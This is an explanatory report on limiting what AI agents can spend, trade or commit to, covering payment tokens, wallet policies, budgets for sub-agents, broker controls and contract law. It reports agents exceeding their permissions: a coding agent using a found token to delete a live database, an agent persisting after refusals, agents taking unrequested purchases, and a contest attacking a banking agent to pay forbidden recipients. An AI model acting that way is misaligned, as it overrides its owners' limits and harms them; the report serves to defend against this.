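The payment company Stripe attaches the spending limit to a shared payment token, which lets a seller charge a buyer's card without seeing the card number. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes the tokens as a private preview. Stripe also works with OpenAI on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which Davidovic and Tourpe describe as the basis for buying products in ChatGPT.

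Each token names a seller, a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time, as the sample request in Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* shows. Stripe's reference page *Class* defines the maximum as the most a seller can collect in total with the token. If the importer's agent gives a supplier a $200 token and the supplier charges $120, it can charge only another $80. The page also lists an optional interval after which the allowance resets.

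This protects the importer from a supplier that charges too much. Whether it also protects the importer from its own agent depends on who sets the maximum. In the process Stripe describes, the agent requests the token and specifies the seller and the amount. If the language model supplies the amount and adds an extra zero, the token will allow a charge ten times too large. The importer therefore needs a separate limit on the tokens its agent can request. According to Vaughn, Stripe introduced a wallet for agents in April 2026 that lets the user set the maximum.

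Visa and Mastercard are adapting their card networks for AI agents. In the pilots that Davidovic and Tourpe describe, agents prepare purchases within predefined limits. To distinguish legitimate agents from malicious bots, the networks register the agents and provide cryptographic signatures and network tokens, which stand in for card numbers. Authenticating an agent doesn't replace a limit on how much it can spend.

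### Wallet policies and prepaid balances

A wallet policy is a set of rules that the wallet's software applies before it signs a cryptocurrency payment. Fireblocks, which provides such wallets to businesses, lets customers set a per-transaction limit, an hourly or daily limit, a list of permitted recipients and an approval threshold. A person uses a phone to approve payments above the threshold. The AI agent never holds the wallet's private key, the secret number needed to sign a payment, so it has to ask Fireblocks to sign each one.

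Fireblocks warns in its documentation that its payment agent has no spending limit of its own. The agent can check that the wallet contains enough money, but without a policy that limits spending, it will pay whatever the merchant asks. Fireblocks suggests a limit of about a dollar per transaction for agents that pay for online data and services. Requiring approval for every payment that small would be impractical, since each review would cost about fifteen times as much as the purchase, using the $15 assumed earlier.

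The simplest limit is a prepaid balance. If the importer puts $500 in a separate account for the agent, the agent can't spend more than $500, even if every other control fails. Fireblocks recommends keeping balances small and topping them up regularly for this reason.

Automatic top-ups weaken the protection of a prepaid balance. Suppose the importer's software restores the balance to $500 every Monday, and a faulty agent starts wasting money on a Monday. If nobody notices for three weeks, the agent can waste $1,500. The balance is then a cumulative limit of $500 a week. It is a fixed maximum only if a person checks the spending before adding more money.

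### When a person must approve

| Method | When a person approves |
|---|---|
| AP2, buyer present | Every purchase |
| AP2, buyer absent | Once, when signing the conditions, unless the merchant asks for confirmation |
| Stripe's tokens | The usage limits include no approval threshold, so the company running the agent decides |
| Visa and Mastercard pilots | Agents act within predefined limits |
| Fireblocks | Only payments above a threshold that the company sets |
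| Prepaid balance | No purchases, though a person may approve the top-ups |

If a person approves every purchase, the agent saves them the work of searching but not of deciding. That suits a household that buys a few expensive things a month. A company whose agent makes hundreds of small purchases a day needs a threshold below which the agent can buy without approval, for the same reasons it needs one for its clerks.

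More than the amount should determine when an agent needs a person's approval. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a system from their company, ChainIT, in which the agent acts alone within set bounds but needs a person's approval for a new payee, a changed destination, a higher value or an irreversible payment method. Each approval covers one exact transaction, so the agent needs a new approval if it changes the amount or the account number. The importer's approval matrix has similar rules for its clerk.

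Human approval also takes time. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that the delay can disrupt a company's cash management and hedging, much as a blocked order can at a trading firm. A company can avoid some of these delays by approving the plan in advance, with a maximum price.

### A policy check, step by step

*AESP* (Wang, 2026), short for Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol, sets out a complete algorithm for deciding whether an agent's cryptocurrency payment can go ahead. The software runs eight checks in a fixed order.

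Wang's sample policy allows payments between 09:00 and 21:00, up to 100 units each and up to 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month in total. Suppose the units are dollars and the agent asks to pay $80 at 14:00. It has $600 in its wallet and has spent $390 in the past 24 hours, $1,500 in the past week and $3,000 this month.

| Step | What the software checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the amount within the per-transaction limit? | $80 is below $100 |
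| 2 | Is the time within permitted hours? | 14:00 is |
| 3 | Is the recipient on the approved list? | Yes |
| 4 | Is the blockchain (the network that records the payment) on the approved list? | Yes |
| 5 | Is the type of transaction on the approved list? | Yes |
| 6 | Has the agent already made a successful payment under this policy? | Yes |
| 7 | Will at least $10 remain in the wallet? | $520 will remain |
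| 8 | Will the totals stay within the daily, weekly and monthly limits? | They will be $470, $1,580 and $3,080 |

The payment passes, so the software reserves $80 from each of the three budgets before signing it. If the agent immediately asks to pay another $80, the daily total would be $550. The request fails at step 8, and the software sends it to the owner, who has 30 minutes by default to approve, reject or modify it.

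An agent can't exceed AESP's limits on its own, but the owner can approve any payment that fails a check. Owners who want a firm limit on how much they could lose through a careless approval have to keep the balance small.

The software reads the amount and recipient from the payment it is about to sign rather than from the agent's description. This applies the lesson of Bithumb and Mizuho, where a check's reliability depended on the accuracy of figures somebody had typed.

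Three features of the design could surprise an owner. An agent can have several policies, and a payment needs to pass only one of them. If the first policy allows $100 per payment and somebody adds an emergency policy that allows $5,000 to anyone, the $100 limit has no effect. The software also keeps a separate total for each currency, so an agent with a daily limit of $5,000 in each of three dollar-backed tokens can spend $15,000 a day. Finally, step 6 covers only the agent's first payment under a policy, so later payments to new recipients need the owner's approval only if the owner uses the list in step 3.

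Wang has written the software but has only planned its evaluation. The evaluation would test 1,500 invented requests, with targets that include an added delay of less than 200 milliseconds. The security also assumes that the agent can reach the signing software only through the policy check. If the agent could reach it another way, it could bypass all eight checks.

### Two requests at once

A person usually makes one payment at a time, but a company may run several agents that draw on the same budget at once. If $5,000 remains and two agents each ask to pay $4,000, the budget can cover only one of the payments.

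| Event | If the software only checks the total | If the software reserves the amount |
|---|---|---|
| The first request arrives | $5,000 remains, so it passes | $5,000 remains, so it passes, and the software reserves $4,000 |
| The second request arrives before the first payment goes out | $5,000 still remains, so it passes | $1,000 remains, so it fails |
| The bank completes the approved payments | The agents have spent $8,000 | The agents have spent $4,000 |

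Without a reservation, the agents overspend by $3,000, although the software checked both payments correctly against the total it had. With ten such requests at once, the agents could spend $40,000. Blackburn and colleagues also list simultaneous requests among the ways a limit can fail, and their system reserves the money before it authorizes a payment.

The software also needs a rule for when to release a reservation. In AESP, it does so only if the signing fails. Once a signed payment has left the software, the agent could still send it to the network, so the $4,000 stays in the total even if no money has moved. This is safe, but it can block valid purchases. If the seller never collects the $4,000, the other agent has only $1,000 left until the window moves on. If the signed payment had an expiry time, the software could safely release the money once the payment could no longer go through.

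When the final price is uncertain, the software should reserve the highest amount the seller could charge, as it would for an open order to buy shares, and release any excess once the price is known.

### Dividing a budget among agents

An agent can also hand part of its work to other agents. Suppose the importer gives a purchasing agent a $10,000 limit, and that agent creates four sub-agents to buy timber, fabric, tools and packaging. If each sub-agent gets the same limit, the five agents can spend $50,000 between them. If each sub-agent then creates four more with the same limit, the 21 agents can spend $210,000, which is 21 times what the importer intended, without any of them exceeding its own limit.

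The parent must therefore divide its budget. If it gives each sub-agent $2,000 and keeps $2,000, the total is still $10,000. A sub-agent can divide its $2,000 again without changing that total. In general, if the parent has *B* to spend, keeps *k*, and gives its sub-agents *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, then

*k* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … ≤ *B*.

Sikaroudi's Concordat software follows this rule. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the software subtracts the sub-agent's allowance from the parent agent's, so they can't both spend it. A parent with a limited budget also can't create a sub-agent with an unlimited one. The budgets can cover computing as well as purchases, which makes sense because a sub-agent costs money to run even if it buys nothing.

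When a sub-agent finishes, the software can return its unspent money to the parent agent. If the fabric agent received $2,000, has spent $1,200 and has $300 reserved for an unfinished payment, $500 can go back immediately, but the other $300 has to stay reserved until that payment is resolved.

Dividing the budget among agents can leave money unused. The timber agent may run out while the other three have $4,500 between them, just as a trading firm can use up its allowance on one exchange and have plenty left on another. The importer could instead let all the agents draw on one shared total, which is more flexible but could let a single faulty agent spend everything. AESP combines the two methods by taking each sub-agent's limits out of the parent's remaining budget and also counting the sub-agent's spending against the parent. A request that fails the checks always goes to the human owner,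 because a parent agent can't approve a payment by its own sub-agent.

The AP2 specification says that one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but the current version leaves out the details. A company that combines AP2 with sub-agents therefore has to divide the budget in its own software.

### Who can change the limit

An agent must not be able to change its own limit the way Citigroup's traders could change theirs. It must also not be able to edit the record of its past spending, since lowering the recorded total has the same effect as raising the limit. Early software has contained errors in these controls. One in Concordat could increase an agent's allowance, and Sikaroudi has since fixed it.

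In AESP, the owner must sign every change to a policy. Raising a budget also requires a fingerprint or face scan, while adding a recipient to the approved list requires only an ordinary confirmation. The software keeps the limits and the running totals in storage that the agent can't write to.

Fireblocks recommends that two people approve any change to a wallet policy. Dual authorization adds little work here, because a company might change a policy once a month while its agents make thousands of payments. Both approvers have to be humans with separate logins. If the importer's finance manager let the agent read her email and approve routine requests for her, the agent could end up as both maker and checker.

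### A test with 14 models

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports the largest test of an external payment check. Between March and August 2026, the company APort ran a public contest in which people tried to make an AI agent at a simulated bank send money to recipients it wasn't allowed to pay. Uchibeke then replayed 4,371 of their attempts on 14 models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In one condition, the bank carried out every transfer the model requested, and in the other, software first checked each transfer against a policy.

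The fairest comparison uses 68,970 cases in which the same model received the same input in both conditions, under policies that allowed payments to one, two or three recipients.

| | Model alone | With the external check |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model requested a payment | 25,362 | 25,420 |
| Cases in which money went to a forbidden recipient | 105 | 0 |

The models requested payments about equally often in both conditions, so the check didn't succeed by making them more cautious. It allowed 25,453 transfers and refused 187 across all the tests of these policies, so it didn't succeed by refusing everything either.

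Uchibeke designed and ran the test and also founded APort, which makes the check. This conflict of interest matters less because the count comes from the transfers themselves and Uchibeke has released the data and the scoring code. Finding zero violations is also unsurprising, since the check refuses any recipient who isn't on the list and the study counts a violation when money goes to such a recipient. The result confirms that the software worked and that no attempt got around it.

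The 105 violations are more informative about the models, but some of them repeat the same discovery. In the full set of tests without the check, 67 of the 140 violations came from one contestant's session. Five of the 14 models had no violations. Better models might therefore make such failures rare, but a company can't predict what the next contestant will try.

The study's main weakness on money limits is that it counted violations by recipient, not by amount. One policy limited each payment to $500, but if a model acting alone had paid $5,000 to the approved recipient, that wouldn't have counted as a violation. The check refused 13 transfers for exceeding a limit, which is too few to show how often models overspend. The test also included no ordinary customers, so it can't show how often the check would block valid payments.

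### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars while trying to make a small donation. Its developer, OpenAI employee Nik Pash, had given it a wallet containing $50,000 and an account on the social network X. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he asked it to turn the money into $1 million and make no mistakes.

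Strangers soon created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly sending small amounts of the token to people who asked for money. On 22 February, a user asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent its entire holding of the token, about 52 million units.

Estimates of the gift's value differ because the token's price was changing quickly and few people were trading it. The agent's post put the gift at a quarter of a million dollars, and Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026) gives a similar figure. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives $441,000, and Pash says about $450,000. The recipient sold the tokens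 for only about $40,000 because such a large sale pushed the price down.

The cause is also disputed. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) blames a crash that erased the agent's working memory. After a restart, the agent reread its old conversations and resumed giving tokens away, but it no longer had a record of the strangers' gift. It bought about $300 of tokens for the donation, then checked its balance and mistook the whole balance for the new purchase. A user quoted by ForkLog suggested instead that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and misread a number by a factor of 1,000.

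Pash's explanation seems more likely, because the agent sent everything it had. For the other explanation to be right, its balance would have had to be almost exactly 1,000 times the intended gift. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and the attention did help Pash. Trading fees raised the wallet's balance to more than $300,000 by the end of the day.

A per-transaction dollar limit enforced by the wallet would have stopped the transfer, whatever its cause. The agent later paid people $500 each for completing tasks, so a $500 limit would have allowed its usual spending. The transfer was 500 to 900 times that limit at market prices, and even the $40,000 the recipient received was 80 times the limit.

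| Control | Would it have stopped the transfer? |
|---|---|
| An instruction to make no mistakes | No, the agent had one |
| A prepaid balance of $50,000 | No, strangers had added tokens worth several times as much |
| A limit that applied only to SOL | No, the agent sent a different token |
| A limit of $500 per transaction, at market value | Yes |
| Approval by Pash above $1,000 | Yes, if he read the request before approving it |

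A prepaid balance caps the loss only if nobody else can pay into the account. The importer's agent could face a milder version of this problem if customers' refunds or suppliers' rebates went into its spending account, so the importer should have that money paid into a different account.

The wallet also needs a rule for assets its owner never planned for, such as this token, which didn't exist when Pash set up the agent. AESP doesn't automatically approve payments in any currency for which the owner hasn't set a limit. Under that rule, the software would have held the donation and every earlier gift of the token for Pash to review, until he set a limit for it.

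## AI agents that trade or sign contracts

European rules on algorithmic trading apply to an order when a computer has chosen its price, size or timing, so they already cover most orders that AI chooses. Contracts are harder to control, because a limit on payments won't stop an agent from accepting a three-year contract that can commit its owner to far more than the agent pays when it signs.

### How European trading rules treat AI

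Suppose an AI model tells a trader at an investment firm that a share looks cheap, and the trader decides when to buy, how many shares to buy, and at what price. Under ESMA's February 2026 briefing, this isn't algorithmic trading unless an algorithm carries out the order. But if the model drafts an order for 5,000 shares at no more than €48 and the trader clicks "approve", the order counts as algorithmic because the model chose the quantity and the price. The firm therefore needs hard blocks and the other pre-trade controls even if a person approves every order. That seems sensible, since Citigroup's trader also clicked "OK" on about $196 billion instead of $58 million.

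Many firms will rent an AI model instead of building one. ESMA holds a trading firm fully responsible for any algorithm the firm buys or rents. The firm must understand how the algorithm works, help set its limits instead of leaving them to the vendor, and be able to suspend it without the vendor's consent. If the vendor is outside the EU and is not authorized as an investment firm in the EU, only the European firm answers to the regulator.

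ESMA also expects firms to allow for the full range of signals their systems might act on, including those from generative AI and from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. If a conventional program uses a formula that caps each order at 10,000 shares, the firm can set its limits based on that maximum. But a language model could still generate an order for 10 million shares even if it has never exceeded 10,000, so its past orders are a poor guide to how large a mistake could be.

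ESMA suggests testing again after changes such as retraining a model or replacing an outside provider. It warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. A firm that rents its model should therefore insist that the vendor announce updates, so that the firm knows when to test.

### What American regulators expect

The American market access rule covers orders from both people and programs, so a broker's limits also apply to orders that an AI agent chooses. FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents, including the risk that an agent goes beyond what its user intended, in its annual report of 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

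FINRA addressed AI agents again on 27 January 2026. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) reports FINRA's concern that agents lack human judgment and tacit knowledge, which may make them hard to supervise. But FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* creates no new requirements and reminds firms that existing rules still apply. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* says clear limits on an agent's authority are becoming a baseline expectation.

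### What brokers let customers' agents do

Brokers began opening ordinary customers' accounts to AI agents on a large scale in 2026. Most use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects AI programs to other services. Finder cites Robinhood's figures of about 200,000 agent accounts and more than $1.6 billion in notional trading volume, or roughly $8,000 per account.

In *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, Inskip (2026) tested seven American brokers whose connections let an agent trade but not withdraw money. The controls vary widely, even between services from the same broker.

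| Service | Who approves each order | Limit on money |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers, standard | The customer | None documented |
| Interactive Brokers, autonomous | Nobody | Cash in a separate partition |
| Robinhood, outside agents | Nobody by default | Money in a separate account |
| Webull, software on the customer's computer | Nobody | $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order by default |
| tastytrade | The agent can clear the check itself | $50,000 of buying power by default |
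| Public, automated strategies | Nobody, once the customer has approved the strategy | None the customer can set |
| TradeStation | The customer | None published |

Interactive Brokers added its autonomous trading service in October 2026. The company's *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* says that before using the service, customers must approve at least ten AI-drafted trades of $100 or more over two weeks. A customer would learn little from ten small trades in a calm market about how the agent would handle $50,000 in a falling one. Confining the agent to a partition of the account is a stronger protection, because the partition holds only the cash the customer moves into it and doesn't allow borrowing or short selling.

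Robinhood similarly restricts the agent's trading to a separate account, although its *Agentic Trading overview* says the agent can read all the customer's other accounts. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises trade approvals that are on by default, but Inskip found that this default covers only Robinhood's built-in agents. The customer has to turn approvals on for an outside agent such as Claude or ChatGPT.

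A separate account caps the total loss, but it doesn't limit how often an agent trades. If an agent with $10,000 buys and sells its whole portfolio 100 times and loses 0.5% each time to the gap between buying and selling prices, it will lose about $3,900 even if the market doesn't move. Webull's default $10,000 limit applies to each order, so an agent can buy $500,000 of shares in fifty orders if the account has enough money.

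Webull's package page lists the maximum order value as a setting in the software's configuration, which in this version is stored on the customer's own computer. An agent that can edit files there might be able to raise its own limit. According to tastytrade's *mcp server*, submitting an order requires a token from a trial run of that exact order. This catches changes to the order between the trial and the submission, but it isn't dual authorization, because an unattended agent can both request and use the token.

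Customers may also overestimate what disconnecting an agent does. Interactive Brokers doesn't automatically cancel pending orders when a customer revokes an agent's access, so revoking access is weaker than a kill switch. Orders in the autonomous service expire at the end of the day, however. The company also warns that an agent linked to an account through a web browser can have full control of it, without any limits. A $1,000 partition therefore doesn't restrict a browser agent that the customer lets log in to the main account.

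Under the brokers' terms, the customer bears the losses. Robinhood says that it doesn't supervise or audit outside agents and that customers are responsible for their trades. But these terms don't release an American broker from its own duty to check orders before they reach an exchange.

### A live contest between six models

In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures, in a contest called Alpha Arena that ran until early November. The models received the same market data and traded without human approval. Because futures require only a deposit, a model could take positions several times larger than its account. On a $50,000 position, for example, a 2% fall in price would cost $1,000, a tenth of the starting sum.

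| Model | Approximate result |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | Gained 22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Gained 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lost 31% |
| Grok 4 | Lost 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lost 57% |
| GPT-5 | Lost 63% |

One contest of less than three weeks can't separate skill from luck, and developers have since replaced all these models with better ones. The results are more useful as a test of the limit. The $10,000 balance capped each model's loss at an amount Nof1 had chosen to risk, but GPT-5 still lost most of its balance. If Nof1 had stopped each model after a 20% loss, the four losing models would have kept about $8,000 each, provided they could have closed their positions near that point. But this rule might have stopped a model that would later have recovered.

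### When an agent's promise binds its owner

Suppose the furniture importer's agent rents eight computers for an AI project at $4 an hour each and leaves them running by mistake. The cost is $768 a day, or $23,040 after 30 days. If the provider bills monthly, a limit on payments takes effect only after the importer owes the money. The importer needs a limit that the provider enforces, such as a maximum number of computers or hours.

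American law generally lets software form contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody at either company knows about it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a court from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent took part, provided the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind. The model law's drafters anticipated in 1999 that programs might one day act autonomously, and they left courts room to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

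The law distinguishes two kinds of authority for human agents. Actual authority covers what the principal (the person or company the agent acts for) has led the agent to believe she may do. If the importer tells its purchasing manager to sign nothing above $10,000, she has no actual authority to sign for $15,000. Apparent authority depends on what the other side reasonably believes because of something the principal did. The importer leads suppliers to believe the manager can sign ordinary supply contracts by giving her that title and letting her negotiate with them. A supplier who doesn't know about the $10,000 limit can therefore usually enforce the $15,000 contract.

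The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as an agent. The practical result is usually the same as if the program were an agent. If the importer connects an AI agent to its business account and lets it place orders, a seller can reasonably take those orders as the importer's own. An internal limit that the seller doesn't know about won't normally undo the contract.

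The importer has a better argument if the seller knew of the limit or had good reason to suspect a mistake. An order for 500 years of bookkeeping software should make any seller suspicious. But if the seller also uses software, nobody may have noticed anything odd. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked mainly at what that side's programmer knew when writing the program, and it upheld the trades. That approach is harder to apply to a language model, since its developer didn't write the terms it accepts.

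The importer would also have less recourse than it has against an employee. It could discipline a manager who ignored her limit, and perhaps sue her, but it can't sue the AI agent, and the vendor's terms may exclude liability, as Robinhood's do for trading.

### A $200 limit and a $5,400 contract

Suppose the importer gives its agent a hard limit of $200 a month, and the agent signs a three-year contract for design software at $150 a month, with no right to cancel early. Each of the 36 payments can pass because $150 is below the limit, but the contract commits the importer to paying $5,400 in total, which is 27 times the monthly limit.

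The limit can even make things worse. If the agent spends $80 on stationery next month before the $150 software bill arrives, paying the bill would bring the total to $230, so the limit blocks the payment. The importer still owes the money and has now missed a payment, which under some contracts makes the whole remaining balance due at once. Canceling the agent's card also stops payments without canceling the contracts the agent signed with it. Robinhood (2026), for example, offers a virtual credit card for agents with optional monthly limits and lets customers delete the card with one tap.

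Whether the importer must pay the $5,400 depends largely on what the seller knew.

| What the seller knew | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the limit | The importer owes $5,400 |
| The agent may spend $200 a month | The importer probably owes $5,400, because $150 a month looks permitted |
| The agent may commit the importer to no more than $200 in total | The importer has a good argument that the contract doesn't bind it |

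The second row shows why disclosure alone isn't enough. A seller who knows the monthly payment limit can't infer from it that a long contract is forbidden. A signed mandate could state that restriction, but this helps only if the seller receives that part of the mandate. In AP2, the budget can be in the payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the payment. The importer should therefore include the maximum total commitment and the longest permitted term among the conditions the merchant checks.

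The importer's own software should also count the full $5,400 before the agent accepts, as with the inventory subscription described earlier. It should take the contract's length from the seller's signed terms, not from the agent's summary of them. If the software can't find the length or the cancellation terms, it should hold the contract for a person to read.

If the agent has already signed, the importer should object as soon as it finds out. If the importer keeps using the software for four months before objecting, a court may decide that it has ratified the contract, meaning accepted it after the fact. The importer would then owe the full amount even if the agent had no authority to sign.

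## How far financial limits justify the same limits for AI agents

The argument for putting money limits on AI agents has five premises.

1. The amount of an action bounds the harm it can do.
2. Software can find out the amount before the action takes effect.
3. The agent can't change the limit or get around it.
4. The limit counts totals across all actions and all agents.
5. Somebody competent decides the exceptions.

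If all five premises are true, a money limit bounds the damage an agent can do. They are nearly true of ordinary bank payments. But an AI agent often has passwords, files and email as well as a budget, which makes every premise harder to satisfy.

### Harm without a payment

Suppose the furniture importer tells its agent to cut the company's software bills. The agent finds a $12 annual charge for the domain name used for the company's website and email, and lets the registration lapse. If the importer sells $20,000 a day online and takes five days to get the name back, it loses $100,000 in sales to save $12. A stranger could also register the name and start receiving the company's email.

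No spending limit would have prevented this, because the agent paid nothing. But a company can also set a minimum by listing the bills that must be paid and having software alert someone when one is overdue. That would protect the domain name, the insurance and the rent if someone remembered to list them.

A command that deletes a database can cost nothing, so even a spending limit of zero dollars would not stop it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which runs software for rental businesses, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the data. The agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave it full rights to the account,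 and used it to send a single deletion command. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but commands from programs took effect at once. The OECD's entry lists the backups as deleted too, but Abdelwahab explains that they had only disappeared from the customer's screen, and Railway recovered the data.

Other victims have lost work rather than records. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes a report that an agent erased the final cut of a Swedish reality series.

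Money limits could cover such actions if each action were given a dollar value. If the importer valued the deletion of its order database at $300,000, the command would exceed any sensible limit. But somebody would have to estimate the harm from every command the agent might use, and the limit would be only as reliable as those estimates. Railway chose a simpler remedy and extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs. The delay resembles holding a payment before settlement, and it works without anyone knowing what the data is worth.

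The first premise is therefore true only of money that leaves an account or that the agent promises to pay. The argument still shows that a money limit caps what an agent can spend, but not that it caps the other damage the agent can do.

### Costs known only afterwards

Unlike the price of most purchases, an agent's own running costs often aren't known in advance. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that software can count the tokens a request to a model has used only when the request is complete. A budget can therefore prevent the next request but can't stop an expensive one partway through. If $1 remains and a request costs $6, the agent overspends by $5.

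The usual reply is to calculate a maximum in advance. Sikaroudi's Concordat software caps the length of each response at the number of tokens left in the budget. If a model's output cost $25 per million tokens, a remaining $1 would pay for 40,000 tokens, and the software could cap the response there. That calculation requires the model's price, which Concordat doesn't have, so the company using it has to supply the dollar amounts.

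In the Lobstar Wilde transfer, the agent mistook the size of its gift, but the wallet's software could have looked up the market value before signing. The transfer is therefore at most a partial counterexample to the second premise. The premise fails outright only where no maximum exists, as in some contracts that charge by usage.

### Ways around a limit

Knight Capital's $2 million limit was the right kind of limit, but nothing connected it to the program that sent the orders. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on provable spending limits for AI agents, reports a similar fault in its own software. Everything an operator could inspect was correct, but the software didn't enforce the limit. The fault cost nothing because the agent was only running a demonstration. The paper suggests asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the code that enforces the limit. The importer could try this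 by removing the $500 check from a copy of its system and running its usual tests. If they all still pass, none of them tests whether the limit is enforced.

An early version of Concordat also failed to enforce a dollar budget once it had run out. Another error, accepting negative amounts, could raise an agent's allowance. A parent agent with $100 that gave a sub-agent −$50 would have ended up with $150.

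The PocketOS case shows a different weakness. The agent used a token it had found, which bypassed the safeguards on Railway's website. Similarly, an agent with a $500 wallet limit could pay with a company card if the card number is in a shared folder. Agents can also persist after being refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, describes an interviewee who refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent carried on by another method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary.

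Developers want some of this persistence, since an agent that can't afford one supplier should look for another. The company therefore has to protect every route to its money, starting with the passwords and card numbers the agent can read. This is ordinary engineering, and there is fairly good evidence that it works. In the APort Vault test, for example, an external check kept any money from reaching forbidden recipients. A company can do more to make the third premise true than any of the other four.

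### A thousand agents with the same fault

A thousand agents might run on one model, each with a $500 limit. If a fraudulent seller wrote an offer that the model misread, every agent would pay $500 for nothing, and the seller would collect $500,000 without any agent exceeding its limit.

If one company owns all the agents, it can solve the problem by capping their total spending. With a cap of $20,000, the software would stop the agents after 40 payments, as long as it reserved each amount before paying, as Wang's AESP does. But if the agents belong to a thousand companies, nobody tracks the total. Each company loses only an amount it had chosen to risk, so its own limit has worked as intended. The seller's bank might notice a thousand similar payments arriving in one account, but there would be no such account to watch if the agents had all sold the same stock instead.

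Shared faults also make losses harder to foresee. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of making a $500 mistake on any given day. The average loss is $5,000 a day whether or not the mistakes are related. If the mistakes are independent, about ten agents go wrong each day and the total loss hardly ever exceeds $10,000. If all the agents go wrong together, the company loses nothing on 99 days out of 100 and $500,000 on the other. It would then have about a 74% chance of seeing no mistakes in a month of testing.

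Real models fall between these extremes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small open model bet on the answers to questions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. They calculate how many independent forecasters a group is worth as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* the correlation. At 0.70, a thousand agents are worth about 1.4. Across different families of models the correlation was 0.40, which would raise the figure only to about 2.5. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, so they probably made the models look more alike than they would when buying timber.

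More capable models aren't necessarily more independent of one another. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The rest of the decision was more similar among the more capable models. Coming from the same company had no significant effect on how similar two models were, but there were only 21 pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company shared more errors, but still concluded that using several models is "not a panacea".

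Similar behavior isn't always harmful. When Ross and colleagues simulated a market, adding AI traders brought prices closer to the true value. They then told every trader, through commentary, that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders. The researchers also used the commentary to instruct the models to use the lower value, so the experiment partly measured obedience. Even so, it shows how one false source could mislead every agent at once.

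A company can reduce the risk by doing some of the work without a language model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system of 21 agents that build investment portfolios, and warns that shared errors could turn the agents' apparent diversity into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several models alongside conventional optimization programs. When losses are spread over many companies, only a bank, an exchange or the model's provider can add them up.

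### How well people review agents' requests

The fifth premise has the most direct evidence against it. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused commands from its programming agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

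An automated check by another AI system blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed only six that the human reviewers caught, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point, to 89.6%.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, since it was making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they would have lost nothing if a file was deleted. People probably take more care with their own money, but a lack of personal stakes alone doesn't easily explain the decline over a session.

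In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent for a day of email and travel tasks, some of which involved spending. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action approved 40% of these seven. About a third of them approved $12 of travel insurance, and about a third approved a $25 airport lounge pass.

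Another group first set its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money and three other kinds of action. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the software asked them about. Some approvals may have been sensible, since a traveler might want the insurance. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so the comparison between groups is not fully randomized.

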